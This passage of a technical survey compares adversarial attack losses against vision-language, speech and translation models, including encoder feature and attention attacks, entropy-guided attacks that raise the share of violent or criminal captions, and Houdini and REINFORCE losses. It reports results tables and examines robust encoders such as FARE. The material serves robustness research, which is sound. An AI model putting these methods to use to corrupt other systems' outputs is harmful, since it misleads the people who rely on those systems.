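- The relation loss is the distance of each patch vector from the centre of its clean cluster. A standard clustering method, k-means, first groups the clean vectors, and patches that show the same object tend to fall into one group.
- The semantics loss grows as the class token becomes less similar to an encoded caption of the image.

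Unlike the feature loss, the relation loss depends on the direction in which a patch vector moves. Suppose a patch vector is a single number with a clean value of 5, and its cluster's centre is 4. Moving it to 6 or to 4 gives the same squared feature loss, 1. The squared relation loss is 4 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the attacker pushes the patch away from its cluster. This loss also has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, because a patch vector rarely sits exactly at its cluster's centre. The semantics loss has one too, but it requires a caption and a text encoder, so the full attack is no longer label-free.

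Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 8/255. The table gives their results for Otter, a model that uses CLIP. The similarity score compares the original image with the new caption, and a lower score is worse for the model. The other columns give the percentage of outputs that human evaluators judged factually wrong, with ten prompts for each type of question.

| Attack | Similarity score | Captions wrong | General questions wrong | Detailed questions wrong |
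|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30.84 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Through the whole model | 26.52 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Semantics loss | 19.26 | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Feature loss | 18.58 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| Relation loss | 17.78 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Feature and relation | 17.51 | 89.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| All three | 16.76 | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

Either the feature loss or the relation loss alone produced nearly all of the attack's effect. Adding the semantics loss to the other two made the attack slightly stronger on captions and slightly weaker on general questions.

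The difference between the encoder attacks and the attack through the whole model is much larger. The whole-model attack spoiled most captions, but on general questions such as "Is there a pen in the image?" it worked barely better than random noise. Its wrong captions were also closer to the truth. For a photograph of a dog lying on the ground, it made LLaVA write "a small puppy sitting on a fence", while VT-Attack produced "a person holding a cellphone". An attacker who wants one image to spoil the answers to many questions, without knowing them in advance, therefore has good reason to prefer an encoder loss.

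### Attention inside the encoder

Each patch in the encoder draws on the others according to attention weights. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, multiply each clean weight in the last layer by its attacked value and minimize the sum of the products. If a patch's clean weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.54 before the attack. Reversing the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 lowers it to 0.18, because most of the attention now goes to a patch that received little before. This loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

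Silva and colleagues built the images on CLIP with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested them on BLIP-2 captioning. On the usual enlarged scale, the COCO score fell from 129.1 to 7.9 with the attention loss, to 19.4 with a loss on the distance between embeddings, and to 7.2 with both. The embedding loss worked better against image classification. At 2/255 it fooled the largest classifier on 98.1 per cent of images, compared with 83.5 per cent for the attention loss. They explain that captions depend on relations between parts of the picture, whereas a label depends on the overall impression. As printed, their combined loss would keep the embedding close to its clean value, so the sign of the embedding term is presumably an error.

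### When the vectors and the answer come apart

A large change in the encoder's vectors does not guarantee a wrong answer. Mei and colleagues proved that when the patch vectors change, the output of a linear projection changes by at least σ times as much, where σ is the projection's smallest singular value (the smallest factor by which it scales any vector's length). If σ is above zero, the language model must receive a different input, but it can still give the same answer.

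Cui and colleagues found many such cases with a related loss, which makes the encoded image less similar to a text describing it. With pixel changes of up to 51/255 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the encoder's accuracy at matching images to their descriptions fell from 42.9 to 0.9 per cent, but LLaVA's accuracy on the questions fell only from 71.6 to 64.8 per cent. The text of these questions is often enough to answer them without the picture. On a general set of questions about photographs, accuracy fell most on "what" questions about the main object and much less on questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can".

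An attack can also hide one object from the model while leaving the rest of the image visible. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reduces the early encoder layers' attention to a chosen region, along with the size of the vectors that the region's patches pass on. The models detected objects in the region up to 98 per cent less often, while their descriptions of the whole image stayed similar. The main experiments did not limit the size of the pixel changes, so they don't show how small those changes could be with the attack still working.

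Small changes in the vectors can also be harmful. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a version of LLaVA on attacked images, starting from an encoder that was already robust. Under attack, its image vectors kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean ones, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP, but its average caption score fell from 92.1 to 43.5 under an ensemble of likelihood attacks at 8/255. Both figures are averages, so they don't prove that the spoiled captions came from the images whose vectors moved least, but they suggest that a drop of a few per cent in similarity is enough if the change lies in a direction to which the language model is sensitive. An encoder loss can find such a direction only by luck, because it never uses the language model's gradient.

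### Encoders trained to resist the attack

Some defenders retrain CLIP so that its output for an attacked image stays close to the original CLIP's output for the clean one. FARE and Sim-CLIP are two such encoders, and either can replace CLIP in an existing model. Malik and colleagues retrained both at a budget of 4/255, combined them with LLaVA and attacked the whole system. The table gives CIDEr scores averaged over COCO and Flickr30k. The single attack uses one reference caption, and the ensemble attack uses several.

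| Encoder | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 |

The retraining helped a lot against the single attack, but the ensemble removed about 85 per cent of FARE's clean score. Part of this loss comes from the attack budget, which was twice the training budget. But even at 4/255, one likelihood attack removed more than a third of the score.

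The FARE defence looks stronger under an encoder attack than under the ensemble attack. When Mei and colleagues attacked the patch vectors of LLaVA with FARE at 8/255, the COCO score fell from 102.4 to 48.6. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the ensemble lowered the COCO score with FARE to 17.9. The two groups used different image resolutions and samples, so the gap is only approximate. A direct test would run both attacks on the same images and the same copy of FARE.

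FARE's training may also protect the wrong vector. According to Mei and colleagues, its training attack moves the class token, which LLaVA doesn't use, so the patch vectors would be protected only indirectly.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still describes FARE's captions as relatively strong at 8/255, in a test where LLaVA with ordinary CLIP failed almost completely. The paper's own encoder scored 1.8 CIDEr points higher than FARE on average. In tests by Malik and colleagues, changing the attack moved FARE's score by 26 points, so a gain of 1.8 means little.

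### Text input

The method does not carry over directly to models that read only text, whose input, as Malik and colleagues point out, consists of discrete tokens. Replacing "before" with "after" should move the representation, because it also changes the correct answer.

Attacking the representations of a text-only chatbot also saves little computation, because they lie inside the language model and the attacker must still run at least part of it. Inserting a word shifts every later token, so the clean and attacked vectors no longer correspond position by position. Speech is closer to images because a model like Whisper has a separate audio encoder, and an attacker could apply the same distance loss to its output.

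### Why a shared encoder helps transfer

If two systems use the same encoder with the same weights, an altered image produces the same damaged vectors in both. Neither language model then receives the original information, though the two models may differ. Wang and colleagues altered images using only the CLIP encoder and tested them on LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter and OpenFlamingo, which connect that encoder to their language models in different ways. All four wrote much worse captions. *Breaking the weakest link* leaves tests of transfer across different architectures to future work.

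Attacks transfer much less well to a different encoder. Mei and colleagues tested images built on CLIP and on FARE against several models. The table gives COCO scores. The budget is 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the other models, whose encoders are not variants of the attacked one.

| Encoder attacked | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
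| None | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images built on CLIP hardly affected three of the four models with other encoders, while images built on FARE, a robust encoder, did more damage to all four. Mei and colleagues explain that superficial changes to an image don't alter a robust encoder's features, so the attack has to find changes that distort the features more deeply, and these also affect other encoders. A robust public encoder can therefore help attackers as well as defenders.

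In other tests, too, attacks transferred unreliably between encoders. Pulfer and colleagues tried 18 public vision models and found that attacks seldom transferred, even between different sizes of the same model. In a retrieval test by Silva and colleagues, attack images built on CLIP made another model, ALBEF, miss the right caption less than 3 per cent of the time.

Developers often adapt a public encoder before using it, and how much this protects them depends on how much they change. Pulfer and colleagues used the public version of the DINOv2 encoder to build attack images, then tested them on adapted versions that classify photographs. Accuracy on the attacked images was 0.2 per cent with the original encoder and 10.4 per cent after LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Retraining all the weights raised it to 92.4 per cent. They also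 acknowledge that resizing or flipping an image can weaken the attack, so two systems with identical encoders may respond differently if they prepare images in different ways.

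## Which words of the answer should the loss count?

Losses based on likelihood, margins or entropy have one term per token, and attackers usually add the terms together. The sum can increase a lot without changing the output, or barely move when the whole answer changes.

Suppose an attack lowers the probability of a token near the end of a caption from 0.90 to 0.501. The NLL rises by 0.59, but with greedy decoding the caption stays the same, because that token is still more probable than all the others combined. If the attack instead lowers the first token from 0.52 to 0.48 and a rival reaches 0.49, the NLL rises by only 0.08, but the caption now begins with a different word and the model continues from that word. An attacker who maximises the summed NLL therefore gains about seven times as much from the first change, even though it leaves the caption the same.

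Some attackers therefore count only part of the answer, such as the words the model is least sure of, one word they want to remove, or the words that carry the content. The evidence so far suggests that this choice affects the kind of errors an attack causes more than the number.

### Words that are easy to change and words that matter

Rounding errors disturb every logit slightly, so they give some idea of which tokens a small disturbance can change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when a model repeats the same computation. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 moved substantially, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. This pattern follows from the softmax, where shifting a token's logit by a small amount δ changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01δ at 0.99.

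Whether the top token changes depends mainly on its margin over the second-ranked token. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, the error built up over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the top token changed from those where it stayed the same.

Changing one token is often enough to change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems in several computing configurations, all with greedy decoding. In BF16, a 16-bit format, over 90 per cent of the outputs differed between configurations, often from an early token. In 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2 per cent differed. Differences that began late in the text had less effect on the final answer.

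But a different text can still be correct. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, single tokens that change the outcome and not just the wording. They took an answer from GPT-3.5, replaced one token at a time with a probable alternative, sampled many continuations from each replacement and recorded the final answers. For one question, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. From that token on, nearly all continuations ended in a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were content words, but others were punctuation marks or spaces.

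Entropy is an imperfect way to find the forks that an attacker who wants wrong answers is looking for. If a model is evenly split between "big" and "large", the entropy is 0.69, but both words lead to the same description. If it gives "2021" a probability of 0.9 and "2024" 0.1 after "The current year is", the entropy is only 0.33, yet the choice decides whether the model names Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as head of state. Computing entropy takes one run of the model, while finding forks by sampling takes far more computation. With three alternatives at each of 100 positions and 30 continuations of each, the attacker needs 9,000 continuations for one answer.

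### After the first changed word

After the attack changes a word, teacher forcing still scores the later words as continuations of the original text. Suppose the clean caption is "Two dogs run along the beach", and the attacked model writes "A man walks along the shore". PGD may then use its steps to lower the probability of "dogs" after "Two", even though the model no longer writes "Two".

An attacker could multiply each token's term by the probability that the model generates all the original tokens before it. If the first two tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the third term would count for 0.24 of its usual value. Under greedy decoding, the terms up to and including the first changed token would count fully and the later ones not at all. This weighting shifts the attack towards the beginning of the answer, which Olivier and Raj also had to weight more heavily in their targeted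 attack on Whisper. But once the first word has changed, the greedy version gives the attacker nothing further to change, even if the new caption is correct.

The alternative is to generate a new answer every so often and compute the loss on that. An entropy loss allows this because it doesn't need a correct answer. Lowering the likelihood of a new answer, however, can undo the attack's progress. If the model has begun to describe a man instead of the dogs, making that description less likely may lead it to describe the dogs again.

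### Raising entropy at the uncertain words only

He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, tested an attack that raises entropy only at the most uncertain 20 per cent of positions in a caption. They took that figure from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning and updated the models only on their highest-entropy tokens. It compared updating on 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of tokens, and 20 per cent worked best. This training result is a reason to try 20 per cent in an attack, but it isn't evidence that 20 per cent is the right share for attacks.

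The attack works as follows:

1. Caption the clean image with greedy decoding.
2. Run the model over the caption with teacher forcing and compute the entropy at every position.
3. Select the 20 per cent of positions with the highest entropy, for instance 8 out of 40.
4. Change the image to raise the average entropy at those positions.
5. Every 50 steps, select the positions again, using the caption of the altered image.

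The full version, EGA, also selects every position whose word is on a list of 100 words. To make the list, He and colleagues attacked a source model and kept the words that the attack most often replaced. They ran EGA for 300 steps on 1,000 COCO photographs, with a budget of 8/255.

They compared it with PGD and three other attacks. VLA adds momentum and varies the input during the search, COA uses a contrastive loss on the visual tokens, and MIE raises its three kinds of entropy at every position. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the new caption incorrect relative to the clean one. They used a list of rules and GPT-4o to identify harmful captions, meaning those that described things like violence, sexual content or crime. Each cell gives figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, in that order. A CIDEr drop of 1 equals 100 points on the usual enlarged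 scale.

| Attack | Success (%) | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.2 / 89.0 / 90.8 | 0.84 / 0.79 / 0.83 | 1.3 / 1.4 / 1.5 |
| VLA | 89.2 / 89.5 / 87.8 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 0.0 |
| COA | 93.6 / 95.4 / 94.7 | 0.88 / 0.93 / 0.92 | 1.5 / 1.5 / 0.0 |
| MIE | 94.2 / 94.8 / 93.6 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.89 | 14.0 / 23.1 / 21.3 |
| EGA | 94.8 / 93.8 / 93.1 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 42.5 / 37.3 / 47.1 |

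The success rates are similar, but the harmful share ranges from zero to 47 per cent. In one example, the attack changed a model's description from someone "holding a spoon" to a person being choked with a rope. Under the usual standard for an untargeted attack, that caption is as successful as a harmless wrong one.

On TextVQA, MIE reduced accuracy more than EGA did on all three models, to 3.7, 3.0 and 9.4 per cent, compared with 5.4, 4.1 and 11.1 per cent for EGA. COA reduced LLaVA's accuracy even further, to 2.3 per cent. EGA again produced harmful answers most often, at a rate of 23 to 29 per cent, compared with about 12 or 13 per cent for MIE and at most 2.2 per cent for the others. The paper gives the PGD baseline's success rate on Qwen as 90.27 per cent, but this is probably a misprint, because the accuracies and the paper's formula imply 80.27 per cent.

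### Does leaving out the other words help?

He and colleagues also ran MIE on only the top 20 per cent of positions and EGA on all positions. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Attack | Positions | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions (%) | TextVQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIE | Top 20% | 0.893 | 39.6 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| MIE | All | 0.897 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 12.5 |
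| EGA | Top 20% and word list | 0.864 | 42.3 | 6.9 | 25.6 |
| EGA | All | 0.877 | 34.8 | 5.4 | 20.6 |

For both attacks and on every model, counting all positions in the loss damaged captions and answers slightly more than counting only selected ones. Selecting positions increased only the share of harmful outputs, but it did so in every case.

This contradicts another part of the paper, where He and colleagues plot the CIDEr drop against the share of positions attacked and write that 20 per cent consistently does better than 100 per cent. They also report in the appendix that attacking every position raised Qwen's harmful share by only 5 percentage points over its clean level, while the ablation table gives a harmful share of 35.8 per cent for EGA on all positions. The word list adds nothing when every position is attacked, so the two experiments should have been nearly the same apart from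 the search method.

The small difference in damage is consistent with the gradient of the entropy, which shrinks towards zero at very confident tokens. These tokens therefore contribute little even when the attacker counts them, unless there are a great many. This doesn't explain why selection doubled the harmful share for MIE.

The perturbation budget also leaves little room for one choice of token positions to beat another. Schlarmann and Hein ruined most of OpenFlamingo's captions with a budget of 1/255, and every attack here had 8/255. When the simplest method already ruins nine captions in ten, a better choice of tokens can add little. The same comparison at 1/255 would be a much better test.

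EGA's small lead over PGD may come from its optimiser rather than its loss. EGA uses Adam, which adapts the step for each pixel value, while PGD uses sign steps. In an ablation with the loss held fixed, switching from PGD to Adam raised the CIDEr drop from 0.833 to 0.869. This gain of 0.036 is nearly as large as EGA's average lead of 0.041 over the PGD baseline. He et al. also don't state which loss the baseline maximised, so its row in the main table can't be used to evaluate the likelihood loss or any other.

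Nor does EGA restrict itself to 20 per cent of the positions, since the word list adds more.

| Positions attacked | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by entropy | 0.807 | 30.5 |
| Words on the list | 0.843 | 32.8 |
| Both | 0.860 | 38.3 |

A fixed list of words, chosen without computing the entropy of the caption under attack, worked better than the most uncertain positions. Perhaps words that changed easily before are a better guide than entropy. Or the list may have selected more positions, which would fit the finding that attacking all positions does the most damage. The paper doesn't report how many it selected.

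Attacking confident positions can also lead to harmful captions. In another experiment, He and colleagues ranked the positions by entropy and attacked one tenth at a time. Attacking the most uncertain tenth made about 26 per cent of Qwen's captions harmful, and 35 to 36 per cent of the other two models' captions. Attacking the most confident positions still made 10 to 20 per cent harmful, about ten times the share for PGD. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from raising entropy, regardless of position.

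### Keeping the prefix up to date

Updating the positions during the attack mattered far more than the number of positions. The table shows He and colleagues' results for different update frequencies.

| Update | CIDEr drop | Harmful captions (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.878 | 39.5 | 1,657 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.869 | 38.3 | 285 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.835 | 30.8 | 242 |
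| Never | 0.642 | 24.5 | 187 |

Without updates, the attack lost about a quarter of its effect on CIDEr. Updating every 50 steps recovered nearly all of the lost effect and took about 50% longer than running without updates. Updating at every step took almost six times as long as updating every 50 steps, for very little gain.

These figures are the best available evidence that a stale prefix weakens an attack, but each update changes both the caption being scored and the set of positions attacked. Running an attack on all positions, with and without new captions, would isolate the effect of the text. If the text accounts for most of the improvement, likelihood attacks that score the clean answer for hundreds of steps may be losing a similar amount of effectiveness, although they would need a different remedy.

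Another experiment suggests why the opening matters so much. He and colleagues had the model continue captions from attacked images after restoring the original image. The harmful share fell only moderately and stayed well above its clean level. When they instead kept the attacked image but replaced the opening with the clean caption, the harmful share dropped considerably. A wrong opening can therefore lead to more wrong text even with the original image, while a correct one partly protects the model from an altered image.

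Teacher forcing on the clean answer always gives the model the correct opening, so the loss on later words is measured in the context that helps the model most. That loss can therefore understate how bad the model's own continuation would be.

At first, the number of steps had a similar effect to the updates. The CIDEr drop was 0.622 after 100 steps, 0.824 after 200, 0.869 after 300 and 0.872 after 400, so the search had more or less finished by 300 steps. The attack did nearly as much damage with sampling at a temperature of 0.9, where the CIDEr drop was 0.848 and the harmful share 37.9 per cent, as with greedy decoding, where they were 0.869 and 38.3 per cent.

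### How far to trust the harmful share

EGA's distinctive result rests on an automatic judge. In a May 2026 revision, He and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge and gave it the image as well as the caption. They compared its verdicts with 400 annotations by 20 people. The judge agreed with the majority on 83.6 per cent of the captions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. Kappa between the people was only slightly higher, at 0.62, so part of the problem is that many captions have no clear correct verdict.

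The judge found 65.5 per cent of the captions that people considered harmful, and people agreed with 74.5 per cent of its harmful verdicts. It therefore labelled about 12 per cent fewer captions harmful than the annotators did, which supports the claim by He and colleagues that the reported shares are conservative. Their claim that using the same judge for every attack makes comparisons fair is less certain. The judge is instructed to mark ambiguous captions as unsafe if they are plausibly harmful, and an attack that raises entropy may well produce more ambiguous text.

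Still, the overall accuracy implies that the judge flagged only about 9 per cent of the captions that people considered safe. Unless GPT-4o was much worse, errors like these can't account for the gap between PGD's 1 or 2 per cent and EGA's 37 to 47 per cent. The entropy attacks do seem to cause a different kind of mistake, but the experiments don't show why those mistakes involve violence and crime in particular.

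### Transfer between models

He and colleagues expected an attack on uncertain words to transfer, because the same words tend to be uncertain in different models. The 15 words that changed most often in Qwen changed in 75 to 96 per cent of cases there, and in at least 70 per cent of cases in InternVL and LLaVA. The table gives the average effect over the six pairs in which the source and target models differ. XTA is an attack designed to transfer between CLIP models.

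| Attack | CIDEr drop on other models | Harmful captions on other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XTA | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| MIE | 0.29 | 11.8 |
| EGA | 0.38 | 22.1 |

EGA transferred somewhat better than MIE, but XTA, which does not select words, did twice as much damage to captions as EGA. He and colleagues describe their result as significantly better than existing attacks, but this is true only of harmful content. XTA is the better choice for an attacker who just wants another model's captions to be wrong.

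### Removing one chosen word

An attacker can also pick the word in advance. Ebrahimi and colleagues pointed out that some errors are much worse than others: translating "good morning" as "attack them" could get someone arrested, while translating it as "fish bicycle" would only confuse people. Their controlled attack tries to remove one word from a translation, such as a name or "not", without choosing what should replace it. The loss keeps only that word's term in the sum, its NLL J(x, y_t).

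In one German sentence, the attack changed the name "Auguste" to "Afuiguste". The model's translation of the name changed from "Augustine" to "Rutgers", and the rest of the translation stayed the same.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to penalise attacks that removed the chosen word by ruining the whole translation. They compared each real attack with a hypothetical perfect one, whose output is the original translation with only that word replaced by a placeholder. To score a real attack, they divided its output's BLEU similarity to the original translation by the perfect output's similarity to it. A ratio near 1 means almost nothing else changed. When the attack removed a swear word from a sentence about feminism, the ratio was 0.52 because much of the sentence changed too. Whether that counts as a success depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

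The attack makes one edit at a time, recomputes the gradient after each, and can change at most 20 per cent of the characters. The table compares it with random edits. The edit counts include only attacks that removed the word, whatever happened to the rest of the sentence.

| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
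| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

Using the gradient reduced the number of edits by about three quarters or slightly less. In the untargeted tests on the same systems, it worked only slightly better than random misspellings. The choice of loss explains only part of this difference, because the untargeted attacker edited every word at once, while the controlled attacker made a few edits one by one. Both controlled attackers took about the same time to run, since computing and sorting the gradients also takes time.

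A loss on one word is also less affected by a stale prefix, as long as the attack works as intended and leaves the earlier part of the translation unchanged. Teacher forcing then supplies the same words that the model writes, so the term for the chosen word remains accurate.

### Counting only the words with content

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss designed to make answers wrong but keep them fluent. The attack corrupts a model's stored weights, but the loss uses only output probabilities, so an attacker could also optimise it by changing an input.

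Raising the cross-entropy of an answer conflicts with keeping it fluent. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency under a model, is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so an attack that raises this average from 1 to 5 raises the perplexity from 2.7 to 148. Many of the tokens counted in the cross-entropy are also words like "in" and "the", which make a sentence grammatical but contain little of the answer.

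Xu and colleagues therefore remove all adverbs, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, articles, interjections and punctuation from the model's original answer. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, this leaves "Mount", "Everest", "located", "Himalayas", "border", "Nepal" and "Tibet". Call the set of remaining tokens K. The attacker minimises the sum of two terms:

L_key = (Σᵢ Σₜ p(t | x, i))², with t running over K and i over all N positions

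L_ppl = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x))

L_key is low when the model is unlikely to write any of the key tokens anywhere, and L_ppl is low when the text is fluent. L_key sums over every position, so moving "Everest" from the second word to the sixth doesn't help the attacker. The hinge in Seq2Sick compares outputs position by position and would count that move as a success. The attacker can also add synonyms to K, such as "pony" alongside "horse", so that the loss no longer rewards replacing one with the other. The NLL of a single fixed caption can't account for synonyms this way.

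L_key also has a different gradient from likelihood, because it uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The gradient with respect to a key token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), so it shrinks once the token has become improbable, and updates do little to tokens that are already suppressed. The gradient is just as small at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.01, so this loss doesn't solve the problem of confident tokens. Xu and colleagues square the sum to strengthen the gradient when the key tokens are still likely. But squaring multiplies the gradient for every key token by the same factor, so it only changes the balance with L_ppl, and PGD with L_key alone would take exactly the same steps without it.

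They tested the two terms separately on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy was 65.7 per cent before the attack. GPT-4o rated the answers' fluency from 0 to 100.

| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 7.6 | 63.0 | 60 |
| L_key only | 0.0 | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| L_ppl only | 63.1 | 65.2 | 14 |

L_key makes the answers wrong and L_ppl keeps them readable. An attacker who cares only about errors should drop L_ppl, since accuracy fell to zero without it.

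The word filter is crude. It would exclude "not" from K, because grammars usually class it as an adverb, although Ebrahimi and colleagues named it as one of the words most worth removing. It also excludes prepositions, but "under" may be the whole answer to a question about where the cup is. It discards "and", "or" and "however" as well, which He and colleagues give as examples of the uncertain words that steer the rest of a text. Neither group tested the other's rule. Nouns are a sensible choice for captions, where the attacker usually wants the model to name the wrong object, but in a long chain of reasoning, changing a "however" could do more harm than changing a noun.

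## Can the attacker optimise the real damage directly?

None of the losses on a model's output probabilities depends on how bad the new text is. An attacker can measure the damage and multiply a margin by it, or try many outputs or edits and favour those that score worst. These attacks have beaten ordinary training losses in several tests, but they often need more computation and can succeed by misleading the program that measures the damage.

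### A margin multiplied by the task loss

Cisse and colleagues were the first to state the problem clearly, and their loss, Houdini, includes the task loss ℓ as a factor. Let g(x, y) be the model's score for a whole output, such as its log-probability. If y is the correct output and ŷ is the one the model predicts, Houdini is

L = P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) × ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. For example, suppose the correct caption is "a brown horse", the wrong one is "a black dog", and the wrong one has a task loss of 0.8.

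| Score of "a brown horse" | Score of "a black dog" | Probability | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Houdini never exceeds the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the wrong output pulls ahead.

To find the gradient, write δ for g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). The probability that γ exceeds δ is the area under the normal curve to the right of δ, so it shrinks at a rate equal to the curve's height, φ(δ) = e^(−δ²/2)/√(2π), as δ grows. With ŷ held fixed, the chain rule gives

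∇ₓL = φ(δ) × ℓ(ŷ, y) × (∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y))

Each step raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the correct one. But while the model's prediction is correct, ŷ and y are the same text, so the task loss is zero and the two score gradients cancel. This leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Cisse and colleagues avoid this by using a different output as ŷ, such as the one with the second-highest score.

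This works best when the two scores are close. At a gap of 5, φ(δ) is about 0.0000015, and at a gap of 15 it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Log-probabilities of whole transcripts can easily differ by more than 15, so an attacker may have to rescale the scores first.

Houdini also optimises the task loss only indirectly. The factors φ(δ) and ℓ only rescale the gradient, so with a single alternative output PGD takes the same steps as it would with the plain difference g(x, ŷ) − g(x, y), whatever the task loss is. The task loss can change the direction only if the attacker uses it to choose ŷ, or adds up the losses for several outputs. The gradient also doesn't favour worse outputs over mild ones. If the model has switched to "a brown pony" and the attacker uses that as ŷ, later steps only increase that caption's lead over y, even though the caption is correct.

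### Houdini on speech

Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini with the CTC training loss on a speech recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2. They attacked 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech. They used the word error rate as the task loss and "Forty Two" as the alternative transcript for every recording. Before the attack, the word error rate was 12 per cent and the character error rate 1.5 per cent. The budget in the table is the largest change allowed to any input value.

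| Budget | Word error rate, CTC loss (%) | Word error rate, Houdini (%) | Character error rate, CTC loss (%) | Character error rate, Houdini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 66.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 51.0 | 85.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 68.0 | 96.1 | 9.3 | 12.0 |

Houdini did more damage at every budget. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell the attacked recordings from the originals 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

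The word error rate probably contributed little to this advantage, because the alternative transcript never changed and the task loss therefore only rescaled the gradient. The gain more likely came from contrasting the correct transcript with a specific wrong one. In targeted tests, when the chosen transcript sounded very different from the speech, the recogniser tended to produce a wrong transcript that did not closely resemble the chosen one. "Forty Two" may similarly have given the search a direction without appearing in the output. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a margin between whole transcripts than for including the task loss. Nafez and colleagues could have used such a margin when they ruled out logit differences for transcripts of varying length.

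The two error rates are hard to reconcile. A character error rate of 12 per cent means roughly two wrong characters for every three words, yet nearly every word counts as wrong. Misplaced spaces could explain part of the mismatch, because one extra space inside a word causes two word errors.

Cisse and colleagues also tried the probit loss, which averages the task loss over copies of the model with random noise added to their weights. Each copy produces its own output, so the damage does influence the direction of the search. With 20 copies and a budget of 0.05, the character error rate rose to 5.97 per cent, compared with 4.50 for Houdini. But the probit loss took at least 20 times as much computation, and listeners could identify every altered recording.

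Cisse and colleagues attacked a model that locates a person's joints in photographs. With the Houdini loss, they disabled the model in about 100 steps, while attacks using the training loss had not achieved the same effect after 300 steps. A conference reviewer of the paper considered Houdini's advantage clear in speech recognition but small in the image tasks.

### Sampling outputs and scoring them

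The damage can steer the search if the attacker averages it over everything the model might write:

J(x) = Σ p(y′ | x) ℓ(y′, y), summed over all possible outputs y′

The task loss of a finished text does not depend on x, but the probability of the text does. J therefore has a gradient even though ℓ has none. Because the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p,

∇ₓJ = Σ p(y′ | x) ℓ(y′, y) ∇ₓ log p(y′ | x)

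This is an average over the model's own outputs, so the attacker can estimate it from a few samples:

1. Sample several outputs from the model on the current input.
2. Score the damage in each.
3. Compute the gradient of each output's log-probability, using teacher forcing on that output.
4. Multiply each gradient by its damage score and take the average.

This is the score-function estimate, also known as REINFORCE. The scorer can be any program or person, because the attacker never differentiates the score.

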